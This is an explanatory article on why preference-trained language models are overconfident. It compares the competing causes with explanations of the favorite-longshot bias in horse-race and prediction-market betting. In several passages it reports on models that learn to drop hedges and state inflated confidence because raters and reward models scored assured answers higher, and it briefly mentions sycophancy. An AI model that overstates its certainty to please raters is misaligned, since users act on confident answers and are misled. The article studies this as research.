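# Diagnosing systematic miscalibration in preference-trained language models

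## Calibration, preference training and the problem of cause

A language model is calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. If a model states 80% confidence in each of 100 answers and 80 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 62 are right, it is overconfident by 18 percentage points.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. One wrong answer given with 80% confidence is compatible with perfect calibration, since one in five such answers should be wrong. Calibration is also separate from accuracy and from discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its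 confidence doesn't help identify which answers need checking.

People tend to act on answers that sound confident and double-check ones that sound hesitant, but models trained on human preferences often express more certainty than their accuracy supports. Developers rarely publish the figures that would show how overconfident their models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include them. Much of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers working on models with downloadable weights.

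### Three places to look for a model's confidence

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Sydney". The model may also include a stated confidence, such as "I'm 90% sure" or a hedge like "I think".

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities give a second measure of confidence, called token-probability confidence. A researcher with access to them can look up the probability of "Sydney", say 0.7.

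A researcher can also measure confidence by asking the model the same question twenty times, with the usual randomness in its output left on, and counting the answers. If it answers "Sydney" twelve times and "Canberra" eight times, its sampled confidence is 60%. The researcher has to count by meaning, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to reduce each response to a short answer, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer. The confidence is the share of responses that give the most common answer.

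A model can be well calibrated on one of the three figures and badly calibrated on another. Ordinary users see only the words. Even a single signal can give different results for the same answers. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, keeping each model's answers fixed and changing only the text placed before the answer when measuring its token probability. That probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. By the first measure, the models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and question set. By the second, they were overconfident in all 20. A claim that a model is overconfident is therefore incomplete without the signal used and how it was measured.

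### From predicting text to pleasing raters

Training starts with text prediction, which produces a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a base model continues a text instead of answering it. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives only the name and the dates of the two terms.

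Pretraining favors calibration in base models because the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this pushes a model's confidence toward its actual accuracy: if a model puts 70% on answers that are right only 60% of the time, moving some probability away from them lowers the loss, and training should find such a simple improvement. They fully prove one step of the argument and have weaker results for the others, but their experiments fit it. Base models that answered directly, without reasoning first, were well calibrated on sampled confidence.

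Post-training is all the training that follows text prediction. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers using the same kind of loss as in text prediction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for post-training, and reports an SFT set of about 13,000 prompts with answers by about 40 contractors. Tülu 3 used about a million examples, most generated by other models.

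In the next stage, preference training, the model learns from raters' comparisons of answers instead of answers they wrote. The InstructGPT labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Two labelers agreed on a pair about 73% of the time. The priorities behind these judgments matter for calibration. During training, the project put helpfulness to the user first, and it asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

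In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use such pairs to train a reward model, typically a copy of the language model altered so that it outputs a single number, a score, for a prompt and an answer. The link between scores and judgments is the Bradley-Terry formula. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

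$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's actual choice. With a one-point lead, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if not.

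The formula has no term for truth. Two answers might give the same date, one of them prefaced with "I'm not sure, but". If raters pick the unhedged answer 73% of the time, its best-fitting score is one point higher, whether the date is right or wrong. Accuracy can affect the score only to the extent that raters notice it and care about it.

The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting point, which is normally the SFT model. To calculate the penalty, take the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, average this over the model's own answers, and multiply by β, a coefficient the developers choose. An answer that has become twice as likely enters the average with a penalty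 of 0.69β, and one that has become ten times as likely with 2.3β. A smaller β allows the model to move further from its starting point to raise its score.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two purposes for this penalty. It keeps the model producing the kinds of answer that the reward model scores accurately, and it preserves variety by preventing a collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The second purpose matters for calibration because such a collapse would drive sampled confidence toward 100% regardless of accuracy. But the penalty depends only on how far the model moves, so it penalizes a move toward the truth as much as an equally large move away from it.

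Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, pursues the same penalized objective without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, both measured against the starting model, and makes the largest updates on pairs it currently ranks in the wrong order. The change in an answer's log-probability, multiplied by β, replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula. An answer's probability, which used to reflect only how likely the text was, therefore also reflects how much raters liked it, and this makes it harder for researchers to interpret as confidence.

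The newest stage is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts tasks such as solving math problems with known answers or writing code that must pass tests, and a program, rather than a rater, checks the result and rewards success. In its basic form, the reward depends on whether the answer is right but not on the model's confidence, so a wrong answer given at 99% confidence gets the same reward as one given at 51%.

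### What "after RLHF" covers

When InstructGPT appeared, comparing a model before and after RLHF was fairly simple. A current model has usually been through every stage above, some of them more than once. Lambert describes the recipe for DeepSeek R1 as a first round of imitation, then large-scale RLVR, then imitation again on about 800,000 examples, and finally a round of reinforcement learning that mixes checkable tasks with preference reward models. A change in calibration during that last round could come from either the checkable tasks or the preference reward models.

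The rater may itself be a language model. For tasks that no program can check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the usual reward model with the language model being trained, which judges answers against written rubrics, using only a small set of human annotations. A human preference for confident prose could still reach such a model through the rubrics, the annotations or the judge's habits, though much less directly than in 2022.

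One model's preference training can also affect another model's SFT stage through the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces the lineage of Olmo 3, a set of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The SFT data for its Instruct version, some 2.2 million examples, draw on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and its DPO data include pairs that a GPT model judged. Overconfident phrasing in the Instruct model after SFT might therefore come from other companies' preference training, even though the model itself had not yet been trained on preference pairs.

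Olmo 3 is also one of the better models for studying which training stage causes miscalibration. Its reasoning version was trained with SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn. With most commercial models, outsiders see only the final version, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for each of these stages. They also released versions trained with RLVR directly from the base model.

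Researchers disagree about which training stage causes miscalibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B and finds that the model is well calibrated after SFT but overconfident after either DPO or reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues (2023) instead identified instruction tuning (SFT on instructions and responses) and synthetic data as the main causes. The findings may differ because the example answers used for SFT differed in content.

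### One overconfident answer, several causes

Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models lose their calibration on sampled confidence after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning. The natural suspicion is that raters like assured answers and that models have learned to supply them, which would move their confidence toward what raters reward and away from what is true.

The cause of a model's miscalibration cannot be identified from its errors alone. Suppose a user asks a post-trained model for the year of a minor treaty, and the model gives a wrong year with 95% stated confidence. Suppose also that, over many such questions, the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right 70% of the time. At least three different causes could produce this record.

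An overconfident "95%" can have different causes. In one case, raters marked down hedged answers, the reward model learned this preference, and the language model learned to write "95%" even when its token probabilities show considerable doubt. In another, assured wording was never rewarded, but training concentrated probability on whichever answer was already most likely (sharpening), so "95%" accurately reflects a distribution that has become too narrow. In a third, the chat format causes the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six models a question with a proposed answer and asked for their confidence as a percentage. Confidence was 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than when the identical answer appeared in the user's turn.

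The right fix depends on the cause of the miscalibration. If raters caused it, the developer needs new judgments or a reward model that does not reward an assured tone in itself. Either change would do little against sharpening, which can happen without raters. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), small models trained with a reward for correctness alone became more overconfident than under any of the other reward schemes compared. For overconfidence from reward-based training, *Know When You're Wrong* proposes a further round of SFT after the reinforcement learning. If the chat format is the cause, the model does not need retraining. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the model's answer into the user's turn before asking how likely it was to be right. This narrowed the gap between base and post-trained models but did not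 close it, so the format appears to be a partial cause.

Choosing the wrong repair can be worse than wasting effort, because it can hide the problem. If a model whose probabilities have sharpened is trained to hedge, it may learn to put "I'm not sure" in front of every answer. Its average stated confidence then falls, perhaps to the right level, and the headline error shrinks. But the model hedges on right and wrong answers alike, and its underlying probability distribution stays as narrow as before.

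Explanations that predict the same data are observationally equivalent, and more data of the same kind does not help to choose between them. Economists encountered this problem when studying the favorite-longshot bias in racetrack betting, where prices overstate the chances of unlikely winners and understate those of likely ones. Bettors could have a taste for risk or could be misjudging probabilities, and both explanations fit the same odds.

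## The favorite-longshot bias and its competing explanations

American racetracks use parimutuel betting. The track pools the money bet on a race, keeps a share called the take, and divides the rest among the people who backed the winner. The bets therefore set the odds. A horse at 4/1 pays a $4 profit on a winning $1 bet, and its odds shorten as more people back it. If all bettors knew the horses' true chances and cared only about their average winnings, each horse's share of the pool would equal its chance of winning, and every bet would lose the same fraction of its stake on average.

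Actual returns vary widely with the odds. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) analyzed all 6.4 million horse starts in US races from 1992 to 2001. Bets at odds of 100/1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked, random bets lost 23%, and bets on the favorite in every race lost 5.5%. At 100/1, a horse must win one race in 101 for its backers to break even, but a 61% loss means that it wins about one in 259.

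R. M. Griffith first documented the pattern in 1949, in *Odds adjustments by American horse race bettors*, by comparing horses' odds with how often they won. Snowberg and Wolfers found it in British and Australian data too, and it has changed little since Griffith's time. If a horse's share of the betting pool is treated as a forecast of its chance of winning, the market is miscalibrated, with forecasts too high for longshots and too low for favorites.

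### Seven explanations

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2008), in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias*, review seven explanations and work each one out for a race between two horses. The oldest is Griffith's own. People overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones, so they bet too much on longshots. A weighting function that Drazen Prelec published in 1998 makes the idea precise:

$$\pi(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{a}}$$

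$p$ is the true chance, and $\pi(p)$ is the chance the bettor acts on, which equals $p$ when $a$ is 1. When $a$ is below 1, the function raises chances under about 37% and lowers chances above that. With $a = 0.928$, it fits Snowberg and Wolfers's data closely. For a horse with a 1% chance, $-\ln p$ is 4.605. Raised to the power 0.928, that becomes 4.126, and $e^{-4.126}$ is about 0.016, so people bet on this horse as if it had a 1.6% chance. By the same calculation, they treat a 90% chance as about 88%.

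Returns depend on the ratio of the true chance to the perceived chance, so an error of only 0.6 percentage points can greatly reduce them. If people keep betting until they expect only to break even, the 1% horse pays as if it won 1.6% of the time, and a dollar on it returns about 62 cents on average, before the take. A dollar on the 90% horse returns about $1.02.

Weitzman suggested in 1965 that bettors know the chances but enjoy risk. A longshot usually loses but occasionally pays a lot, so its payoff varies far more than a favorite's. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's version, the value of a bet is its average payoff plus a bonus proportional to the variance. Bettors keep backing the longshot until its lower average return cancels the bonus. Other economists suggested that bettors like the small chance of a very large win, or the bragging rights from picking an outsider. Snowberg and Wolfers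 show that these variants lead to the same predictions as a love of risk.

Ali's 1977 explanation requires only that bettors disagree, and the typical bettor can be both correct and indifferent to risk. Suppose the favorite has a 71% chance of winning, the median bettor knows this, and everyone stakes the same amount on whichever horse looks like the better deal. The favorite can't attract 71% of the money, because only half of the bettors think its chance is higher than that. With one of the belief distributions in Ottaviani and Sørensen's example, the market settles at 62%, because 62% of bettors think the favorite's chance is higher than 62%. The favorite is then underpriced by 9 percentage points.

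In Hurley and McDonough (1995), informed bettors know the true chances but can't profitably correct the odds all the way. Suppose the track keeps 20% of the pool in a two-horse race, and uninformed bettors have put too little money on a horse with an 80% chance of winning. Informed bettors back that horse until it holds 64% of the pool. They stop there because a dollar on it now returns a dollar on average ($0.8 \times 0.8 / 0.64$). The other horse has a 20% chance but holds 36% of the pool, so a dollar on it returns only 44 cents on average. Informed bettors would like to bet against it, but the track doesn't offer that bet.

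The remaining three explanations also depend on private information. Isaacs (1953) considered one large, well-informed bettor, who lowers the odds on the money already bet with each extra dollar. If other people have put $50 on each of two horses and this bettor knows that one has a 75% chance, the most profitable bet is $36.60, which leaves that horse with only 63% of the pool. In Shin's explanation, from the early 1990s, a monopoly bookmaker sets the odds and shortens them, proportionally more for longshots, to protect against customers with inside knowledge.

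Ottaviani and Sørensen's own explanation, from 2006, is that many partly informed people bet at the last minute without seeing one another's bets. In their example, three quarters of the informed money goes to the horse that will win. Anyone who saw the final totals could identify the winner with certainty, but betting has closed by then, and the odds imply at most a 75% chance that the horse will win.

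All seven explanations predict a bias in the same direction. Ottaviani and Sørensen report that empirical researchers have therefore struggled to tell them apart, and have mostly asked which ones also explain something else, such as how odds move before a race or when people place their bets.

### Why win bets fit both risk-love and misperception

Snowberg and Wolfers group the explanations into two classes and represent each by a single typical bettor. In the risk-love class, the bettor knows the true chances but values money in a nonlinear way. Let $U(O)$ be the value of winning a bet at odds of $O$/1, on a scale where losing is worth 0 and not betting is worth 1. A bettor who is indifferent between betting and not betting satisfies

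$$p\,U(O) = 1$$

In the misperception class, the bettor values money linearly but acts on a distorted chance $\pi(p)$. A $1 bet that wins returns $O+1$ dollars including the stake, so indifference requires

$$\pi(p)\,(O+1) = 1$$

Each model has one free function, $U$ or $\pi$, and the data show only how often horses win at each level of odds. The horse with a 1% chance in the Prelec example would start at about 61/1 if there were no take. Under misperception, the bettor thinks its chance is 1 in 62. Under risk-love, the bettor knows its chance is 1 in 100 but values a win at 61/1 at 100 units, whereas a risk-neutral bettor would value it at 62. Repeating this at every level of odds produces a complete weighting function or a complete utility function, and either one fits the data perfectly.

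This equivalence applies to average returns at each level of odds. In the published version of their paper, Snowberg and Wolfers acknowledge that win bets could in theory separate the two causes if researchers compared the whole set of horses on offer in different races. Jullien and Salanié tried this in 2000 and their results favored misperception, while Gandhi's results in 2007 favored preferences. Both analyses required so much computation that the researchers had to assume particular shapes for the functions, which may have affected their results.

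### A test with compound bets

Snowberg and Wolfers solved this problem by looking at other bets available to the same people. An exacta is a bet on the first two horses in order, a quinella is a bet on the first two in either order, and a trifecta is a bet on the first three in order. If a utility function or a weighting function describes bettors correctly, the version estimated from win bets should also predict the prices of these bets without further adjustment. Researchers can test a language model in a similar way by asking it about two events separately and then about both together.

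The first step is to estimate $U$ and $\pi$ from win bets. The second is to work out the chance that horse B comes second if horse A wins, since nobody bets on that directly. Snowberg and Wolfers used a standard formula that treats the contest for second place as a new race without A: B's chance of winning divided by one minus A's. The third step is to compute the odds of the exacta, $E_{AB}$, under each model. Writing $O_A$ for the odds on A to win and $O_{B|A}$ for the odds on B to come second if A wins, the risk-love model gives

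$$E_{AB} = U^{-1}\big(U(O_A)\,U(O_{B|A})\big)$$

and the misperception model gives

$$E_{AB} = (O_A + 1)(O_{B|A} + 1) - 1$$

The two models imply the same odds for any single horse but different odds for an exacta. Suppose A has a 20% chance of winning and B has a 10% chance of coming second if A wins. The exacta then has a 2% chance, and fair odds would be 49/1. With $a = 0.928$, the misperceiving bettor treats the 20% as 21.1% and the 10% as 11.4%, and multiplies them to get 2.4%, or odds of about 40/1. The risk-loving bettor knows that the exacta has a 2% chance and pays as much for it as for a horse with a 2% chance of winning, which gives odds of about 34/1.

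Finally, Snowberg and Wolfers compared the predictions with actual payouts. They converted both into the price of a contract that pays $1 if the bet wins, and measured the average error as a percentage of the actual price.

| Bet | Bets compared | Risk-love error | Misperception error | Share of bets where misperception was closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
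| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

Misperception did better on all three, and by the widest margin on the trifecta, which has the most parts. The formula for second place is only approximate, because a favorite that fails to win may have been injured, which would also make it unlikely to come second. Snowberg and Wolfers therefore repeated the test with second-place chances estimated directly from race results. Misperception still did better, with errors of 24.4% against 33.7% on exactas and 49.0% against 98.0% on trifectas.

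They also ran a stricter test that made no assumption about second place. Under each model, the odds on the winning exacta and quinella give a probability that the favored horse finished ahead, given which two horses took the first two places. Across 60,288 races, the misperception model's probabilities were positively related to the actual results (a regression coefficient of 0.63), while the risk-love model's were negatively related (−0.59).

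The sign is negative because the risk-love model tends to lower the estimated chance of whichever horse actually won. When a 4/1 horse beats a 9/1 horse, the average odds are 39/1 for the exacta and 20/1 for the quinella. At face value, those odds give the 4/1 horse a 52.5% chance (21/40) of having finished first. The model assumes that a 39/1 bet carries a larger markup for risk than a 20/1 bet, so it reduces the exacta's chance by more, and the estimate falls below 50%. When the 9/1 horse wins instead, the recorded exacta is the one at 44/1, and the model lowers that horse's chance too.

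### The limits of the test

Snowberg and Wolfers concede the most important limit of their test, which is that their misperception formula assumes bettors judge each part of the exacta separately and multiply the results. A bettor might instead judge the combination as a whole. In the example above, that bettor would apply the weighting function directly to the 2% chance, treat it as 2.9%, and accept odds of about 34/1, the same odds the risk-love model predicts. The test therefore can't distinguish misperception of the whole bet from a love of risk. The evidence counts against both and supports the narrower claim that people misjudge the parts and then combine them.

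Snowberg and Wolfers cite laboratory experiments in which people fail to treat a two-stage gamble as a single gamble. They also note that if bettors judge a compound bet as a whole, the theories of Ali, Shin, and Hurley and McDonough belong to the class whose model predicts less accurately. But they describe their own labels as inaccurate, since each class includes several theories. A curved $\pi$ may reflect a preference for some types of gamble instead of a mistaken belief. The better model's average error on exactas is still more than a quarter of the price, and neither model explains the patterns at long odds well.

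Another objection is to the assumption of a single typical bettor. In *Does Belief Heterogeneity Explain Asset Prices*, Gandhi and Serrano-Padial (2012) fitted a market with two kinds of bettor, neither of whom cares about risk. About 70% hold nearly correct beliefs, and the rest have widely scattered ones. This model explained prices substantially better than either love of risk or the probability weighting of prospect theory. A small share of bettors can produce the bias because most of the mispricing is in horses with less than a 1% chance of winning. In the fitted model, only about 5% of bettors would choose such a horse over an average one, which is enough to match the overpricing in the data. A single typical bettor who explained the same prices would need tastes or beliefs very different from those of most people in the market.

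Gandhi and Serrano-Padial also compared maiden races with other races at the same track on the same day. Maiden races are for horses without a racing record, so bettors have less information about them. The bias was much stronger in these races. Greater disagreement about unfamiliar horses can explain this difference, but a fixed taste for risk or a fixed weighting function can't easily do so. In the fitted model, the proportions of the two kinds of bettor were the same in both types of race, but beliefs varied more in maiden races.

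In *From Aggregate Betting Data to Individual Risk Preferences* (2019), Chiappori, Salanié and colleagues, including Gandhi, allowed bettors to differ in their attitudes to risk and concluded that matching the data required probability weighting. Gandhi's work on racetrack betting has supported explanations based on preferences in 2007, differences in belief in 2012 and probability weighting in 2019, each time under different modeling assumptions.

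### Odds published by the racetracks

If bettors do misjudge probabilities, the racetracks may be misleading them, as Green, Lee and Rothschild (2019) argue in *Parallax and Tax*. Before betting opens, American tracks publish a forecast of the odds on each horse, called the morning line, which has no effect on payouts. Green and colleagues collected these forecasts every morning for more than a year and found that they understated favorites' chances and overstated longshots'. Horses with a morning line of 1/1 started at 1/2 on average, and horses at 30/1 started at odds longer than 50/1.

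In one model, casual bettors believe the morning line and bet accordingly, which puts too much money on longshots. Professional bettors then arrive late and back the underpriced favorites, encouraged by discounts that tracks give to large customers. They stop when no profitable bets remain, but because they still pay some of the track's take, part of the bias remains. The model closely predicts the returns at different odds without any free parameters and without assuming that bettors enjoy risk or distort probabilities.

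The best evidence for this explanation is the variation between tracks. The final odds showed no favorite-longshot bias at tracks where the morning line was well calibrated, and severe bias where it was badly distorted. Love of risk or misperception could explain this only if bettors' risk preferences or perceptions differed greatly between tracks. The pattern also holds in Hong Kong, Japan and New Zealand, where tracks publish ratings instead of odds and studies have found no bias.

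The case for deliberate deception is weaker. *The Favorite-Longshot Midas* (Green, Lee and Rothschild, 2018), an earlier version of the 2019 paper, called the practice "profitable deception", and the 2019 paper estimates that misleading casual bettors raises some tracks' income by as much as 25%. That would give those tracks a motive, but it doesn't show intent. Oddsmakers describe their job as predicting how the public will bet, so a track with a more biased public might publish a more biased line simply because it is predicting that public's bets. But this can't fully explain the bias in the lines, because they understate the gap between favorites and longshots even as predictions of the final odds.

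### Markets with no bias or a reversed one

The bias also depends on how a market sets its prices. Green and colleagues note that it generally reverses in bookmakers' odds on American team sports, where longshots bring better returns than favorites. Whelan (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market*, found the usual direction in bookmakers' odds on 56,004 professional tennis matches, but argues that the standard explanations can't account for it. If customers overpaid for longshots because of their tastes or mistakes, a competing bookmaker could offer slightly better odds and win their business. Whelan's explanation is that customers disagree and bookmakers dislike risk. Longshot bets make a bookmaker's profits less predictable, so bookmakers offer worse odds on them.

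On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents is supposed to mean a 30% chance. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied more than 300,000 prices on Kalshi from 2021 to April 2025. Buyers of contracts that cost less than 10 cents lost over 60% of the money they spent, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. Traders who accepted someone else's offer showed a stronger bias than those who posted offers. To reproduce these results, Bürgi and colleagues needed both modest disagreement between traders and a slight tendency to overestimate small chances.

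On Polymarket, whether longshot purchases lose or make money on average depends on how researchers average the returns. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 588 million trades. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3% of the money spent, although the margin of error includes zero. They lost 6.3% when every contract counted equally, but gained 4.1% when the researchers grouped related contracts into events, such as all the candidates in one election, and counted every event equally. The first two methods gave the losses more weight because returns tended to be worse in events with many contracts and in events that attracted the most spending on longshots.

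Some of the simpler explanations fit the same data poorly. Traders at every level of experience lost money on longshots, and so did traders in markets without fees. People who regularly bought longshots did no worse per dollar than other buyers, which counts against blaming a fixed group of especially poor judges. Sports contracts did not show the bias, and longshots in those markets made money.

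The bias also varies with a contract's subject. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, estimated that Kalshi contracts priced at 75 cents paid off about 89% of the time in politics but only 69% of the time in weather. Political prices were too close to 50%, as at the racetrack, while weather prices were too extreme, especially in the last two days. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, found a similar pattern in contracts on daily maximum temperatures. Six hours before the day's peak, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. Two days ahead, cheap contracts were overpriced by less than one percentage point, and that error faded as the peak approached. A general tendency to underestimate large chances would instead make favorites underpriced.

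Prediction markets also offer compound bets. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, studied Kalshi parlays, which pay only if every one of several teams wins. Moshrefi kept only parlays on separate games, bought when the prices on the individual games were well calibrated, so the fair price was close to the product of those prices. Parlays on two to four games sold at almost exactly that price. The typical markup rose to 7% for eight games and 31% for eleven, though few trades were that long. Errors in the individual prices can't explain the markup, because there were hardly any. It could come from buyers who want a lottery-like payoff, from fees, or from sellers who charge for the difficulty of estimating a joint probability, and Moshrefi's data fit all three.

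## From betting explanations to candidate causes in a model

Suppose again that a post-trained model states 95% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time. At least five causes could produce the gap. The model's internal estimate could be wrong. Raters or reward models could give higher scores to answers that sound sure. Training could concentrate probability on fewer answers, regardless of what raters prefer. The chat format could raise the model's confidence in its own answers. Or the gap could come mostly or entirely from how it was measured.

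### How each cause would work

By the time a model states its confidence, its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) hold some information about whether the answer is right. If that information points to 95%, the stated figure is an accurate report of a mistaken estimate. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati et al., 2026) looks for such information with probes, simple models that read the activations directly. If a probe recovered a much better calibrated figure, the fault would probably lie in the report rather than the estimate.

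With biased rewards, the estimate may be sound and the report inflated. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models tend to favor high stated confidence, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that most of those it tested usually score a plain wrong answer above the same answer with doubt expressed. Even a mild preference can have a large effect on the trained model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the formula for the model that maximizes the RLHF objective:

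$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's probability for an answer, $r$ is the answer's score, β is the penalty coefficient, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β at 0.1, a one-point lead in score for the unhedged version of an answer, which reflects a 73% preference among raters, multiplies its odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A model that initially hedged nine answers in ten would then hedge about one in 2,450. Actual training may stop far short of this optimum, but it still shifts the model toward less hedging, whether the answers are right or wrong.

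Sharpening can occur without a rater. Suppose that on some type of question a model's first choice is right 60% of the time and its second choice the other 40%, and that it gives the two answers in those proportions. Its sampled confidence is calibrated, and it answers correctly 52% of the time ($0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4$). Always giving its first choice would raise that to 60%, so a reward for correctness alone favors 100% sampled confidence in an answer that is right 60% of the time. By the formula above, a penalty with β at 0.1 would limit that confidence to 92%.

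*Know When You're Wrong* argues that, in practice, repeated updates from common reinforcement learning algorithms push even a slightly better answer toward certainty. DPO has a similar effect because it rewards a wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers, regardless of how probable either should be. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* shows that recent models put almost all of their probability on one option, even when the prompt implies a probability for each. This result doesn't identify which training stage is responsible.

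Some accounts fall between biased rewards and sharpening. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Xiao and colleagues (2025), who attribute miscalibration to "preference collapse", in which training on preferences concentrates probability on the favored answer and leaves little for alternatives that might be correct.

The chat format could matter because an answer in the assistant's turn looks like one the model has already chosen. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model then treats that choice as evidence that the answer is right. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would instead raise confidence in answers from the user's turn. The researchers also asked models for their confidence in each of four options, only one of which could be correct, so the four figures should total 100%. Depending on how they asked, the total averaged 198% to 315% when the options appeared in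 the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% when they appeared in the user's turn.

A flawed test can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. If 5% of a test's answer key is wrong, a model that is always right and always certain will appear 5 points overconfident. A flawed test can also hide overconfidence. Paleka et al. (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that information from after the forecast date often leaks into tests on past events. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a system that combines several language-model forecasts, gives an example. A model asked whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 might search for "Google stock price analysis" and find an article that gives the outcome. Its high confidence would look justified in the test but not when it forecasts real future events.

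### Matching the causes to the betting theories

A wrong estimate by the model corresponds to misperception by the bettor, except that the model reports the distorted chance $\pi(p)$ and the bettor acts on it. Prelec's function can describe both, but $a$ must be above 1 for an overconfident model, not below 1 as for the bettor. With $a = 1.5$, for example, a 70% chance becomes 81%.

Biased rewards in a model's training correspond to a bettor's love of risk. A risk-loving bettor knows the true chances but still overpays for longshots. Similarly, a model may have a sound estimate but state a higher one because higher estimates scored better in training. Unlike the bettor's behavior, however, the model's behavior results from the raters' preference rather than its own.

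A rater who can't check an answer may reward its assured tone even when the answer is wrong. Of the explanations that Snowberg and Wolfers put in the risk-love class, "bragging rights" are a weaker match for this behavior than Conlisk's 1993 theory, because a bettor can brag only after winning. In Conlisk's theory, buying a bet on a longshot gives some pleasure whatever happens in the race.

The chat format has only a loose counterpart among the betting theories. Snowberg and Wolfers mention theories by Henery (1985) and by Williams and Paton (1997) in which bettors dismiss a share of their losses as the result of unusual conditions. Both cases involve overconfidence in one's own choices, but bettors explain away results they have seen, and a model isn't shown any results. Sharpening has no clear equivalent in the betting theories.

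In Hurley and McDonough's theory of limited arbitrage, an error persists because the track's take makes it unprofitable to correct the price fully. In a language model, training on text prediction penalizes misplaced confidence. If there are two possible answers and a model puts 99% on one that is right 70% of the time, its average loss is 1.39, compared with 0.61 if it puts 70% on that answer. A reward that depends only on correctness does not penalize the extra 29 points, and neither does a reward model that scores tone and content but not calibration. Such training provides no incentive to correct overconfidence, whatever its cause.

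### Where the comparison breaks down

Ali's explanation depends on disagreement among the many people who set a betting price by staking their own money, so it can't apply directly to a model's confidence, which comes from one system that stakes nothing. Qiu and Qiu cite Manski's finding that, even in betting, a price doesn't identify traders' average belief when the traders differ in their beliefs or attitudes to risk.

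The direction of the error also usually differs. Racetrack prices are too moderate, while models' confidence is usually too extreme. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found every model it tested overconfident on 300 prediction-market questions, although prices on such markets often err toward moderation. But some American sports markets show a reversed bias, and *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in models' probabilities for soccer results.

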